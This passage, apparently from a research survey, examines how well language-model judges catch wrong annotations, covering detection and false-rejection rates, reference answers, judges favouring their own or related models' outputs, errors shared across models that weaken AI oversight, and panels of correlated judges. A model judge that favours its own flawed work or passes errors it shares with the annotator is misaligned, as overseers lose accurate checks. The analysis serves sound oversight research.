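| Overall accuracy | 92.5% | 90.7% | 90.7% | 81.5% |

Accepting every annotation gives the highest accuracy even though it leaves the most errors, and Gemini 2.5 Pro leaves the fewest errors but has the lowest accuracy. Sound annotations outnumber wrong ones by about 12 to 1, so a one-point rise in the false rejection rate cancels the accuracy gained from a rise of about 12 points in the detection rate.

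Balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the acceptance rate for sound annotations, avoids this. A judge that accepts everything scores 50%, the typical judge about 60%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 69%. But the judge with the higher balanced accuracy is not necessarily the better filter. Per 1,000 annotations, Gemini would remove 21 more wrong annotations than the typical judge, but also 113 more sound ones.

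Missing verdicts can also distort the rejection rate. If a pipeline counted them as rejections and they were as common as in this study, the typical judge's rejection rate would rise from 5.6% to about 15%.

### Other tasks, other errors

Judges have done much better on some other material. *DKL* (Bhushan, Pulivarthi and colleagues, 2026) used Llama 3.1 70B to clean two sets of test questions and answers about technical handbooks. The judge rated each pair from 1 to 10 based on accuracy, relevance, clarity and usefulness, and the filter dropped every pair that scored below 10. Human reviewers examined 100 of the pairs and found 24 that were ill-formed, meaning vague, incomplete or impossible to understand without the surrounding text. The filter removed about 71% of these, though with only 24 cases the 95% interval runs from roughly 51% to 85%.

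The filter dropped 26% of the first set and 32% of the second, while people had judged 18% and 30% of samples from those sets ill-formed. If the 71% detection rate holds for both full sets, about half of the removals in the first set and two thirds in the second were justified, and the false-rejection rate was around 15% to 17%, about as high as Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Requiring full marks probably explains much of both rates. A reader could also notice these defects in the pair itself, whereas a judge of programming advice has to work out what the program does.

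*The RAT* (von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues, 2026) studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers a question using documents from a search. GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, judged answers to questions that require two Wikipedia passages. It rejected 57% to 68% of the wrong answers, depending on which model had written them, and 6% to 12% of the correct ones. With a second prompt, which asked whether the search had found what was needed, it rejected 81% to 83% of the failed searches and 23% of the successful ones.

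The answer judge detected more than twice as many errors as the typical judge of programming feedback, but filtering with it would produce a worse training set. When the three answering models used the same search method, only 30% to 33% of their answers were right, and the judge accepted 52% to 57%. These figures imply that 92% to 96% of the rejections were justified, but 41% to 53% of the accepted answers were wrong. (One table in the paper instead puts the share of correct answers at 21%, which does not fit the judge's rates.) For the programming comments, most rejections were mistakes, but 94% of the accepted comments were sound.

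The reference standard in this study was unusually strict, counting an answer as correct only if it matched the stored answer exactly, including capital letters and articles. Some of the "wrong" answers that the judge accepted may have been correct but worded differently, so the true detection rate could be higher.

Von Däniken and colleagues also tested whether a large number of these verdicts could replace human labels. They added 5,000 judged examples to 200 human-labeled ones. The width of the 95% interval for the share of correct answers shrank only from 12.5 to 11.5 percentage points, and the average error of the estimate hardly changed.

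People also find it difficult to pick out rare bad work. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared panels of models with crowdworkers at finding low-quality texts. Both struggled, though the models did better overall. Panels of frontier models agreed more closely with developers' careful judgments than panels of cheaper models did. This matters for filters because developers often choose a cheap judge when they have many annotations to check.

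In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two rounds of human annotation marked 176 and 154 errors, and only about a third of the marked passages overlapped. OpenAI's o3-mini marked far fewer errors than people did, but its marks were accurate. So a judge can miss many errors and still usually be right when it rejects an annotation.

### Judges in 2026

Newer judges may well detect more wrong annotations, but published figures often make this hard to determine. For *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), the researchers labeled 540 texts for faithfulness to their input, and another 108 held back for testing. They balanced both samples so that unfaithful texts would not be rare. Claude Opus 5 agreed best with the human labels on both samples, but the researchers measured agreement on a graded scale, which gives no detection rate until someone decides which grades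 count as errors. Opus 5 was also too expensive for the full study, so they used Kimi, which shows that the best available judge is not necessarily the one that does the filtering.

For *UDHRBench* (Raad, Morssy and colleagues, 2026), experts labeled 4,496 model answers for conformity with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They found 2,445 aligned with the declaration, 1,116 misaligned, and most of the rest mixed. A judge model detected misalignment with a weighted F1 score of 89.8%. F1 combines precision with the share of cases found, and the weighted version averages the scores of all classes according to their size, so the largest class counts most. If the score covered only the aligned and misaligned answers, a judge that never rejected an aligned answer could reach 89.8% while catching about 70% of the misaligned ones. A judge that rejected some aligned answers would have to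 catch more misaligned ones to reach the same score.

Low detection rates also still occur, as in the 2026 study of ordering agents by Zhang and colleagues.

### Reference answers

The best-supported way to improve a judge is to give it a correct answer to compare with. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 160 questions written by finance professionals and 40 questions on mathematics and reasoning. Six models answered all 200 questions. Three people graded each answer, and the researchers left out the 14% of answers that received no clear verdict. Five of the models then served as judges with no reference answer, with one the judge had written itself, or with one written by a person.

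The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. These are the results for GPT-4o when it graded one answer at a time:

| Questions that GPT-4o itself had answered | No reference | Its own answer | Human-written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Incorrectly | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |

When GPT-4o could not answer a question itself, it was barely better than chance at grading other models' answers, and consulting its own answer did not help. With a human-written answer, it graded responses to the same questions well. The two rows are not directly comparable, because kappa also depends on the mix of right and wrong answers. The other four judges also agreed more with the experts when they had a human-written reference. The small model Qwen 2.5 7B did better with a human-written reference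 than GPT-4o did without one.

Kappa does not separate missed errors from false rejections, but Krumdick and colleagues also report that human references reduced both. The judges were models from 2024 or early 2025. Current models can answer many more questions, which should make them better judges, but current annotators also make fewer mistakes that are easy to detect.

In a small test in *DKL*, Bhushan and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B the correct answer to each question and compared its verdicts on a model's answers with human verdicts. The judge rejected 39 of 43 wrong answers when the answering model had worked from memory, and all 18 when that model had received relevant passages. It therefore detected over 90% of wrong answers, compared with 25% in the programming study, but the tasks differ and the answers came from a fairly weak model whose errors may have been obvious. The judge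 also rejected 9 of 50 correct answers. Eight of these were written from memory, and answers of that kind were longer and the human graders agreed less about them.

However, a reference has to be correct. When Krumdick and colleagues put an error into some of the human-written answers, the judges rejected many correct answers. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, average agreement was 0.21 with a wrong reference, 0.46 with no reference, and 0.69 with a correct human-written one. It was 0.61 with references that GPT-4o had written and people had checked. Checking a model's answers may therefore be nearly as good as writing new ones, but skipping the check is risky. Of the 40 GPT-4 reference answers that came with the mathematics and reasoning questions, 15 were wrong or reached the right result through invalid reasoning.

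Reference answers are of limited use when the annotation is the answer, because a developer who already has every correct answer doesn't need an annotator. They are more useful for checking worked solutions or many attempts at the same question. Having the judge write its own reference costs less. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) uses this method and notes that judges tend to be better at recognizing correct answers than incorrect ones. The results for GPT-4o suggest that a self-written reference adds little on the questions where a judge most needs help.

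### Similar examples, criteria and tools

Showing a judge correct answers to similar problems may also help it detect wrong annotations. *Detecting Errors in AI-Generated Annotations*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, introduces SAGE, a method that gives the judge a few examples close in meaning to the item before it scores the annotation. The researchers prove that, under the assumptions of their model, such examples raise the scores of correct annotations and lower those of wrong ones. They report consistently better error detection in text generation, image captioning and classification.

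The findings on references give some support for this, but also a reason for caution. When Krumdick and colleagues gave judges a reference answer to an unrelated question, average agreement was 0.50, close to the 0.46 without a reference, so an example probably has to be relevant to help. But judges did worse with a relevant reference that contained an error than with no reference, and similar examples with wrong labels could mislead them in the same way. A developer who takes the examples from unchecked model output runs that risk.

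A single fixed example seems to help less. The prompt in the programming study included one, and most judges still missed over three quarters of the errors. In *Real-World Summarization*, models marked more errors after the researchers showed them a correct example and changed the instructions on how lenient to be, so the effect of the example alone is unknown. Marking more errors also doesn't prove that the models found more real ones.

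Itemized criteria are popular, but the evidence that they improve detection is limited. The judges of programming feedback followed a fixed series of steps and gave a separate verdict on each comment, with little success. The filter in *DKL* considered four named qualities and detected far more, but it was not compared with a simpler prompt, and requiring full marks would have raised detection regardless of the criteria. If one failed criterion is enough for a rejection, adding criteria works much like the minority veto. For example, if each of four criteria wrongly fails 2% of sound annotations, independently of the others, together they reject nearly 8%. The additional detection may justify these false rejections, but a developer can only find out by measuring the rates of detection and false rejection with and without the list.

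A judge with tools can run code instead of predicting what it will do, and search a text for a name instead of relying on recall. The judges in the programming study worked from text alone. Of the 453 invalid comments, 91 referred to code that was not in the student's program, and a simple search could probably find many of these. Finding all 91 would catch 20% of the errors, slightly more than the majority vote of 14 language models caught. For the 362 comments with wrong advice, a judge could apply the suggested change and rerun the assignment's tests, unless the advice is too vague to turn into code.

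## Errors that the judge and the annotator share

A judge's detection rate depends on whose errors it checks. Suppose an annotator makes 100 errors, 60 of which the judge would also have made. The judge accepts all 60 and rejects 90% of the other 40, so it catches 36 errors and its detection rate is 36%. The detection rate would be 90% on a calibration set from another annotator whose errors the judge does not share.

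If these errors are in a batch of 1,000 annotations and the judge also rejects 4% of the 900 sound ones, it rejects 72 in total. A developer who uses the 90% figure in the Rogan–Gladen formula estimates an error rate of 3.7% before filtering and about 0.4% among the accepted annotations. The actual rates are 10% and 6.9%. Shared errors make up 60% of all errors before filtering and 94% afterwards.

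### Self-preference, relatedness and correlated error

A judge can accept an annotator's errors for several reasons, which the literature often confuses. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favor its own outputs beyond their merit. Two models are related if they belong to the same family, such as two sizes of Qwen 2.5, or if one learned from the other's outputs. Their errors are correlated if they make the same mistakes more often than chance would produce, which can happen without self-preference or relatedness. For example, a judge trained on text that wrongly calls Sydney the capital of Australia may accept that answer from any annotator, model or human.

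Replacing the judge with an unrelated model removes self-preference, but any errors that the new judge shares with the annotator remain. It is also not always clear which models are related. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) counts the base version of Llama 3 and the version with further training as separate families, because the two often behave very differently.

### Whether judges prefer their own answers

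*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) reports the best-known early experiment, which used models that are now long out of date. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarized 2,000 news articles. Each model then chose the better of two summaries, its own and one by another model or a person. In a separate prompt, the researchers asked it which of the two it had written. They asked every question twice, once with the summaries in each order.

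Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time. The models also tended to prefer their own summaries to each other's, and when two models disagree in this way, at least one is wrong. When they trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries, self-preference increased along with recognition. They suspected that recognition causes the preference, but acknowledged that the correlation does not prove it.

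A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* using mathematics, multiple-choice and programming questions, where the correct answer is known. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. On the mathematics problems, when Qwen2.5 72B chose its own answer and only one of the two was correct, its own was correct about 97% of the time.

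But when the model's own answer was wrong and the other was correct, it chose its own 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because the model was rarely wrong when the other answer was correct. The 86% matters more for a filter, since the detection rate depends only on wrong annotations. However, these judges chose between two answers rather than accepting or rejecting one, so the 86% does not translate directly into a detection rate of 14%.

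Even the 86% may not be favoritism, because a judge that cannot solve a problem may be unable to tell which answer is right, whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured how much less often the judge chose the replacement. They reran experiments from four earlier studies, and this control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. In the rerun of the news experiment, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were 18 to 23 percentage points less likely to choose their own inferior summaries than those of other models.

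Some of the larger models still favored their own answers. Qwen2.5 72B was about 20 points more likely to choose its own wrong answer than another model's, in mathematics and on a general knowledge test, though the mathematics result comes from only 20 problems. Roytburg and colleagues got similar results when they used only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, so a shared belief probably doesn't explain the remaining preference.

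This finding means that most of the apparent favoritism in most judges is not self-preference, but a wrong answer does just as much damage to the training data when the judge accepts it because it failed to recognize the error. The finding also fits Krumdick and colleagues' result that GPT-4o graded barely better than chance on questions it could not answer.

Other studies control for quality by comparing verdicts on the same answer. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts a trusted "gold" score from the score a judge gives its own answer. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's ranking of its own answer with other judges' rankings of it. Eight recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered 620 questions from practicing doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers without knowing which model had written each one. On average,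 a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges did. The difference ranged from 0.32 positions for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competing ones, but this figure overstates its self-preference because the judges as a group also ranked Opus first. Opus placed its own answers only 0.97 positions higher than the other judges did. Qwen 3.8 27B preferred its own answers in only 18.8% of comparisons, yet it still ranked them higher than the other judges did.

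Hiding the names of the models that wrote the answers is not much of a remedy for self-preference. Ansari and colleagues found that judges favored their own answers without seeing any names, and did so slightly less when they saw the names. Doctors have not finished reviewing the answers, so we cannot yet tell from the study which judges were right. A judge would also count as self-preferring if it correctly noticed a strength in its own answer that the other judges missed.

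*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found no self-preference when GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 graded with a rubric. Luna scored Sonnet's answers 0.012 higher than its own, and Sonnet scored its own answers 0.003 higher than Luna's. The study tested only one model per family, so this is weak evidence that rubrics prevent self-preference. In the medical study, judges favored themselves about as much with five grading criteria as without any.

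### Judges that are related to the annotator

Developers often train a small model on a large model's answers, then use the large model as a judge. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied this arrangement in *Preference Leakage*. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained two smaller models, the students, separately on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against each other.

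The judges often favored the students trained on their own answers, an effect the researchers call preference leakage. Their leakage score compares a student's win rate under its related judge with its average win rate under both judges. If that average is 50%, a score of 23.6% means the student wins about 62% of comparisons under the related judge and 38% under the other. The scores below are for students based on Mistral 7B and trained on data from GPT-4o, Gemini, or models trained on their answers.

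| Relation of the judge to the model that wrote the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

The leakage score was close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 for both types of student. The judges were no better than chance at recognizing their students' answers, so the preference doesn't seem to depend on recognition. A small classifier could tell the three students apart 82% of the time, so the training had left traces in the text. Rewriting the answers to remove stylistic traces reduced the leakage in some pairings.

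Li and colleagues measured preferences between student models rather than missed errors, so their scores cannot be converted into detection rates. But the results suggest that a judge may favor the work of an annotator trained on its outputs almost as much as its own, so an annotator with a different name from the judge is not necessarily independent of it.

A judge can rate answers from its own model family higher than other judges do, even if no model judges its own work. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) used two sizes of model from each of four families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Their Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7% support, counting a win as one and a tie as half, while judges from the other families gave the same answers 42.1%. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0%, compared with 54.4% from the others. Both families therefore had a 7.6-point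 advantage with their own judge. The Yi judge's scores alone would not have revealed this, because 49.7% looks impartial.

The judges favored answers from their own model family, by 3.4 points for Llama and 8.4 for Gemma. This preference remained when the researchers controlled for human judgments of quality. Familiarity may partly explain it, because the judges assigned a higher probability to the wording of answers from their own family. Accounting for this reduced the same-family effect by 61%.

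*CoEval* (2026) drops every judge from the same company as the model under test. This removes judges' family preference from the result, but not errors that models from different companies share.

### Shared errors without favoritism

Language models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On a second set, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

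Models from the same company shared more errors, and more accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them. Some of this agreement is probably because one wrong option is more tempting than the others, which would lead even unrelated models to choose it.

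These figures help show how realistic the opening example is. Suppose a judge works out its own answer and accepts an annotation only if it matches. An error then gets through only if the judge gives the same wrong answer. If the judge misses half of the questions that the annotator missed, and gives the same wrong answer to 60% of those, it shares 30% of the annotator's errors. To share 60% at that rate of agreement, it would have to miss every question that the annotator missed. The example is therefore pessimistic for a typical pair of different models, but not for a model that checks its own work.

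Kim and colleagues tried this kind of matching with strong models as judges in place of the answer key. The judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from their own company, and underestimated models better than themselves.

Judges that read free-text answers have a similar bias. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judges mark answers from 39 models without an answer key. They also measured how similar each judge was to each model on the multiple-choice version of the questions, with a formula of the same form as Cohen's kappa:

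similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The measure has to correct for chance agreement because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time agree on at least 81% of questions. It counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability that each model gives to each option.

Goel and colleagues found that every judge gave higher marks to models similar to itself, even after they controlled for the models' accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Qwen2.5 7B scored 41% on the multiple-choice questions and the Llama model scored 51%. They also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

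The closest real counterpart to the opening example involves medical images. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small models answer questions about scans and other images. Each model then judged wrong answers from all six, without being told which model had written them. For all six judges, the odds of accepting an error were higher when the error was their own, by a factor of 2.3 to 8.5 after adjusting for how lenient each model was as a judge and how convincing its errors were. A judge that accepts half of the other models' errors would therefore accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

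Asking a model to solve the problem again without seeing the first answer gave little protection. When the first answer was wrong, the new one repeated the error or was compatible with it in 79% of cases. A narrower check worked better, in which the model identified a visible difference between two possible answers, then looked for that detail in the image without knowing either answer. This overturned 24% of the wrong acceptances, but also 12% of the correct ones.

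The problem may be partly specific to this material, since Jin and colleagues found false acceptance to be 22 to 34 percentage points lower on general images. Even so, a calibration set of other models' errors would have overestimated how well each of these judges checked its own work.

### How many independent votes a panel contains

Adding judges helps less if they make the same mistakes. If n judges are equally accurate and the average correlation between their errors is ρ (the Greek letter rho), their average vote is about as reliable as that of a smaller number of independent judges:

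effective number of votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Nine judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.7 count as 9 / 6.6, or about 1.36, judges with uncorrelated errors. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above 1 / 0.7, or about 1.43.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to models that labeled how pairs of sentences relate, using the majority label from 100 people as the reference. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, used pairs of answers with a known preference. *SynthAVE* (2026) measured the judges in a pipeline that labels products for online shops.

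| Panel | Judges | Average correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: models from seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE*: combinations of models and prompts | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

The three leading models were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Errors were about as correlated between leading models from different companies (0.42 on average) as among three Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between leading models and small ones was lower, at 0.07.

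A larger effective number does not guarantee better verdicts, because it measures how much the judges' errors overlap, not how many errors they make. A mixed panel of six leading models and five small ones had 3.8 effective votes, but its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. On a second dataset, about the safety of answers, the mixed panel did best. The panel in *SynthAVE* outperformed each of its members, while Kohli's panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%.

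Counting every vote as separate evidence can also produce false confidence. In one example from Hossain and colleagues, ten judges voted on 100 pairs of answers. The difference between the two sets of answers was statistically significant when the votes were treated as 1,000 independent observations, but not when each pair was counted once. This happened in up to 28% of their comparisons.

Asking one judge repeatedly gives the least new information. In their July 2026 audit, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang sampled several verdicts from each model. The correlation between errors was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. Five verdicts from one judge are therefore worth little more than one independent vote for Qwen3 and 1.3 to 1.4 independent votes for MiniMax. Panels of different models also did worse than independent judges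 would have.

The audit also shows how much the choice of judge affects accuracy. Yang and colleagues kept the annotations fixed, changed the judge and compared each judge's verdicts with human labels on four datasets. No judge was best on all four. Replacing the smallest Qwen3 model with the largest raised accuracy from 46% to 68% on one dataset but lowered it from 60% to 53% on another.

### What agreement between judges can establish

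Disagreements between two judges show only the minimum number of mistakes they made. In the subagent study described earlier, GLM-5.2 both wrote and judged the trajectories, and GPT-6 Sol agreed with 91 of 100 verdicts. One of the two must be wrong about each of the other nine, so they made at least nine mistakes between them. Both could also be wrong about any number of the 91 verdicts they agreed on.

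Agreement is still useful for sorting annotations. Kohli's nine judges all gave the same label on 319 items, and that label was correct 90.9% of the time, well above the panel's overall accuracy. But they agreed on a wrong label for the other 29 items, which nine equally accurate judges with independent errors would almost never have done.

A second judge can catch some of the errors that the first one shares with the annotator. Suppose the filter in the opening example adds a judge that shares only 40 of the 60 errors and catches 90% of all the others. If a rejection by either judge removes an annotation, and the judges otherwise err independently, the share of errors caught rises from 36% to about 58%. The false-rejection rate also rises, from 4% to nearly 8% if the second judge has the same rate as the first. Of the roughly 42 errors that remain, 40 are ones that both judges share with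 the annotator. Changing the voting rule, as in the four-vote veto, cannot catch an error that every judge accepts.

Some pipelines send human reviewers only the annotations on which judges disagree. This settles disputes efficiently, but the reviewers never see the errors that all the judges accept. To find those, reviewers also need to check a random sample of the annotations every judge accepted. If they check 200 and find no errors, up to about 1.5% of such annotations could still be wrong, at 95% confidence.

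## What rejections reveal about model annotators

If a judge rejects 12% of a model's labels, some of the rejections may come from the model's mistakes, some from the judge's mistakes, and some from items or guidelines that allow more than one reasonable answer. A better annotator would fix only the model's mistakes. Fixing the ambiguity would require clarifying the guidelines or dropping the ambiguous items.

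### Reviewing both piles

People can tell these causes apart by reviewing random samples of rejected and accepted annotations. At least two reviewers should assess each annotation independently, without seeing the judge's verdict. If they agree that a rejected annotation is wrong, the annotator made a mistake, and if they agree that it is sound, the judge did. If they still disagree after comparing their reasons, the item or the guidelines are probably ambiguous. The comparison matters because one reviewer may have missed something, as often happened with the two people who reviewed the ordering agent's conversations.

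The next table shows an invented example, in which a judge rejected 1,200 of 10,000 annotations and people reviewed 100 from each pile.

| Reviewers' conclusion | Of 100 rejected | Of 100 accepted | Estimate for all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 50 | 3 | 864 |
| Sound | 30 | 92 | 8,456 |
| Disputed | 20 | 5 | 680 |

Half of the rejections are justified and 30% are the judge's mistakes. Disputed annotations are four times as common among rejected annotations as among accepted ones, so ambiguity makes a rejection more likely. But about 440 of the 680 disputed annotations were accepted, because the judge accepts far more annotations than it rejects.

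The estimate of the annotator's errors is uncertain because it depends on three wrong annotations among the 100 accepted ones reviewed. The 95% interval for the share of accepted annotations that are wrong runs from about 0.6% to 8.5%, or 55 to 750 wrong annotations in the accepted pile. If the aim is to measure the annotator's error rate, extra reviews should therefore go mostly to that pile.

### A discard rate that rose with model size

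Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, trained a small detector to predict whether a language model's answer is hallucinated, meaning factually wrong. To get labeled answers, they had GPT-5 mini compare each answer with a reference answer and label it factual or hallucinated. GPT-5 mini then rechecked the answers it had labeled hallucinated, this time without the reference. If it now judged an answer correct, Fujikawa and Sato discarded that answer instead of relabeling it as factual. They did not recheck answers that GPT-5 mini had first labeled factual.

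GPT-5 mini was thus both annotator and judge, and it had less information as judge. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, the discard rate in the training data was 17.8% for answers by Llama 3.1 8B, 21.2% for Mistral Nemo 12B and 23.9% for Llama 3.3 70B. The annotator was the same in all three cases, and only the answering model changed.

One possible explanation is that larger models make fewer errors, so a larger share of the flags are false alarms. The published counts allow a rough test. Each cell below gives the figures for the 8B, 12B and 70B models, in that order.

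| Question set | Discards as a share of all answers | Discards as a share of flagged answers | Discards as a share of discards plus answers labeled factual |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 17.8%, 21.2%, 23.9% | 25%, 32%, 41% | 39%, 39%, 36% |
| Natural Questions | 9.9%, 13.3%, 16.3% | 15%, 25%, 38% | 22%, 22%, 22% |
| BioASQ | 6.9%, 10.7%, 12.8% | 13%, 24%, 33% | 13%, 16%, 17% |
| TriviaQA | 3.3%, 3.4%, 3.1% | 12%, 16%, 27% | 4%, 4%, 3% |

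If every discarded answer was correct, the annotator had flagged them all by mistake, and the last column shows the share of correct answers it flagged this way. On SQuAD and Natural Questions, that share hardly depends on which model wrote the answers. The discard rate would then have risen simply because larger models gave more correct answers, each with about the same chance of a false flag, and made fewer errors, so false flags became a larger share of all flags.

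The same counts could also arise if every discarded answer was wrong. Without the reference, the judge would then have accepted 25% of the errors flagged in the smallest model's SQuAD answers and 41% of those in the largest model's, perhaps because larger models make more convincing errors. But on two question sets, the judge's mistakes would have had to grow almost exactly in step with the number of correct answers. That would be quite a coincidence, so false flags are the more likely explanation for those two sets. BioASQ fits this explanation less well, since its last column rises from 13% to 17%.

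Ambiguous questions might explain the large difference between SQuAD and TriviaQA, which neither of the previous explanations accounts for. People wrote the SQuAD questions about particular passages, and the models answered without seeing those passages. A question such as "How many people attended?" has many defensible answers if the event isn't specified, but only one matches the reference. Trivia enthusiasts wrote the TriviaQA questions to make sense on their own. Reviewing a few hundred discarded answers by hand would show how much each cause contributes, but Fujikawa and Sato considered it infeasible to label their own answers at the scale they needed.

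A low discard rate can also hide an unstable annotator. LongFact, a set of prompts that call for long answers, has no reference answers, so GPT-5 mini relied on its own knowledge in both passes. It discarded only 1.4% to 6.6% of the answers, which Fujikawa and Sato attribute to the two passes sharing the same knowledge. But with Mistral Nemo and the shorter of two length limits, GPT-5 mini had flagged only 179 of 1,000 training answers, and it reversed its verdict on 64 of those, or 36%. That share is close to the highest on SQuAD, even though the second pass had no less information than the first.

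### Agreement measured on the survivors

Fujikawa and Sato compared GPT-5 mini's labels with human ones on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions with answers that humans have labeled correct or incorrect. They applied the same recheck to 2,000 answers and discarded 147. For the remaining 1,853, they report 95.3% agreement.

GPT-5 mini had labeled all 147 discarded answers as hallucinated. Agreement before discarding would have been 88.3% if people had judged all these answers correct and 95.7% if they had judged them all incorrect. The 95.3% therefore applies only to the labels that were kept, and the annotator's accuracy on all 2,000 answers could be as much as 7 points lower.

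Even among the annotations that survived filtering, nearly all of GPT-5 mini's mistakes were false alarms. It flagged 83 of the 980 correct answers and missed only 4 of the 873 incorrect ones. Because nearly half of the answers were incorrect, 91% of the flags were justified. That share would be much lower on easier questions, where fewer answers are incorrect. If GPT-5 mini also flagged 8.5% of the correct answers that Llama 3.3 70B gave on TriviaQA, it would produce around 300 false flags, and only 343 flagged answers remain in that training set. The false-alarm rate is probably lower on TriviaQA, but the TruthfulQA result doesn't establish that.

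Agreement between two models can also serve as a filter. *MUCH* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset for testing methods that estimate how reliable each claim in a model's answer is. Four small models wrote 6,448 answers, which a program split into 34,145 claims. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were given excerpts from a relevant Wikipedia page, and each labeled every claim correct or incorrect. The researchers dropped 1,568 answers because the two models disagreed about at least one claim, and another 7 for technical reasons.

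Two people labeled a sample of claims from before the filtering and a different sample from after it. These are the results, measured with Cohen's kappa:

| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | 0.753 | 1 (by construction) |
| First and second person | 0.797 | 0.922 |
| Models and first person | not measured | 0.821 |
| Models and second person | not measured | 0.848 |

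The two people agreed much more often after the filtering, so many of the dropped answers probably contained claims that are hard for anyone to label. Their disagreement is good evidence of ambiguity, whereas disagreement between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 alone would not have been.

On the claims that survived filtering, the models' agreement with people is 0.07 to 0.10 lower than people's agreement with each other. Dentan and colleagues conclude that the two are nearly equal, but they only seem so if one compares the models' agreement after filtering (0.82 to 0.85) with human agreement before it (0.80). Nobody measured how well either model agreed with people on the full set, which a developer would need to know before using GPT-4o to label new answers without a filter.

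The guidelines also affected the number of disagreements. An early version had a third label, "neutral", for ambiguous or irrelevant claims. The models rarely used it, and it caused most of the disagreements between annotators, so the researchers removed it. Annotators then had to label every ambiguous claim correct or incorrect, and the researchers relied on the filter to remove claims on which GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 disagreed. If both models happened to choose the same label, the claim stayed in the data with a label that looks certain.

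The dropped answers were also longer, with an average of 8.5 claims compared with 4.3 in the surviving ones. A long answer has more claims for the models to disagree about, and one disagreement was enough to drop it. If the models disagreed about 5% of claims at random, this rule would drop 19% of answers with four claims and 34% of answers with eight. A dropped answer in this dataset may therefore contain several clear claims and one difficult one.

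### Which way the errors go

In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated an earlier study of programs that detect hate speech written by language models. They could not label all their new texts by hand, so they used GPT-5 mini. To check it, they first had it relabel the texts from the original study, which people had already labeled. Its labels matched the human labels on 6,772 texts (86.4%) and differed on 1,066.

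In 748 of these differences, people had labeled the text non-hateful and GPT-5 mini labeled it hateful. In 270, the labels were reversed, and in the remaining 48 GPT-5 mini had used a third label, for texts in which a model refuses to answer. The published precision and recall imply that GPT-5 mini labeled about 18% of the non-hateful texts as hateful and about 7% of the hateful texts as non-hateful. It labeled 52% of the texts hateful overall, compared with 46% for the human annotators.

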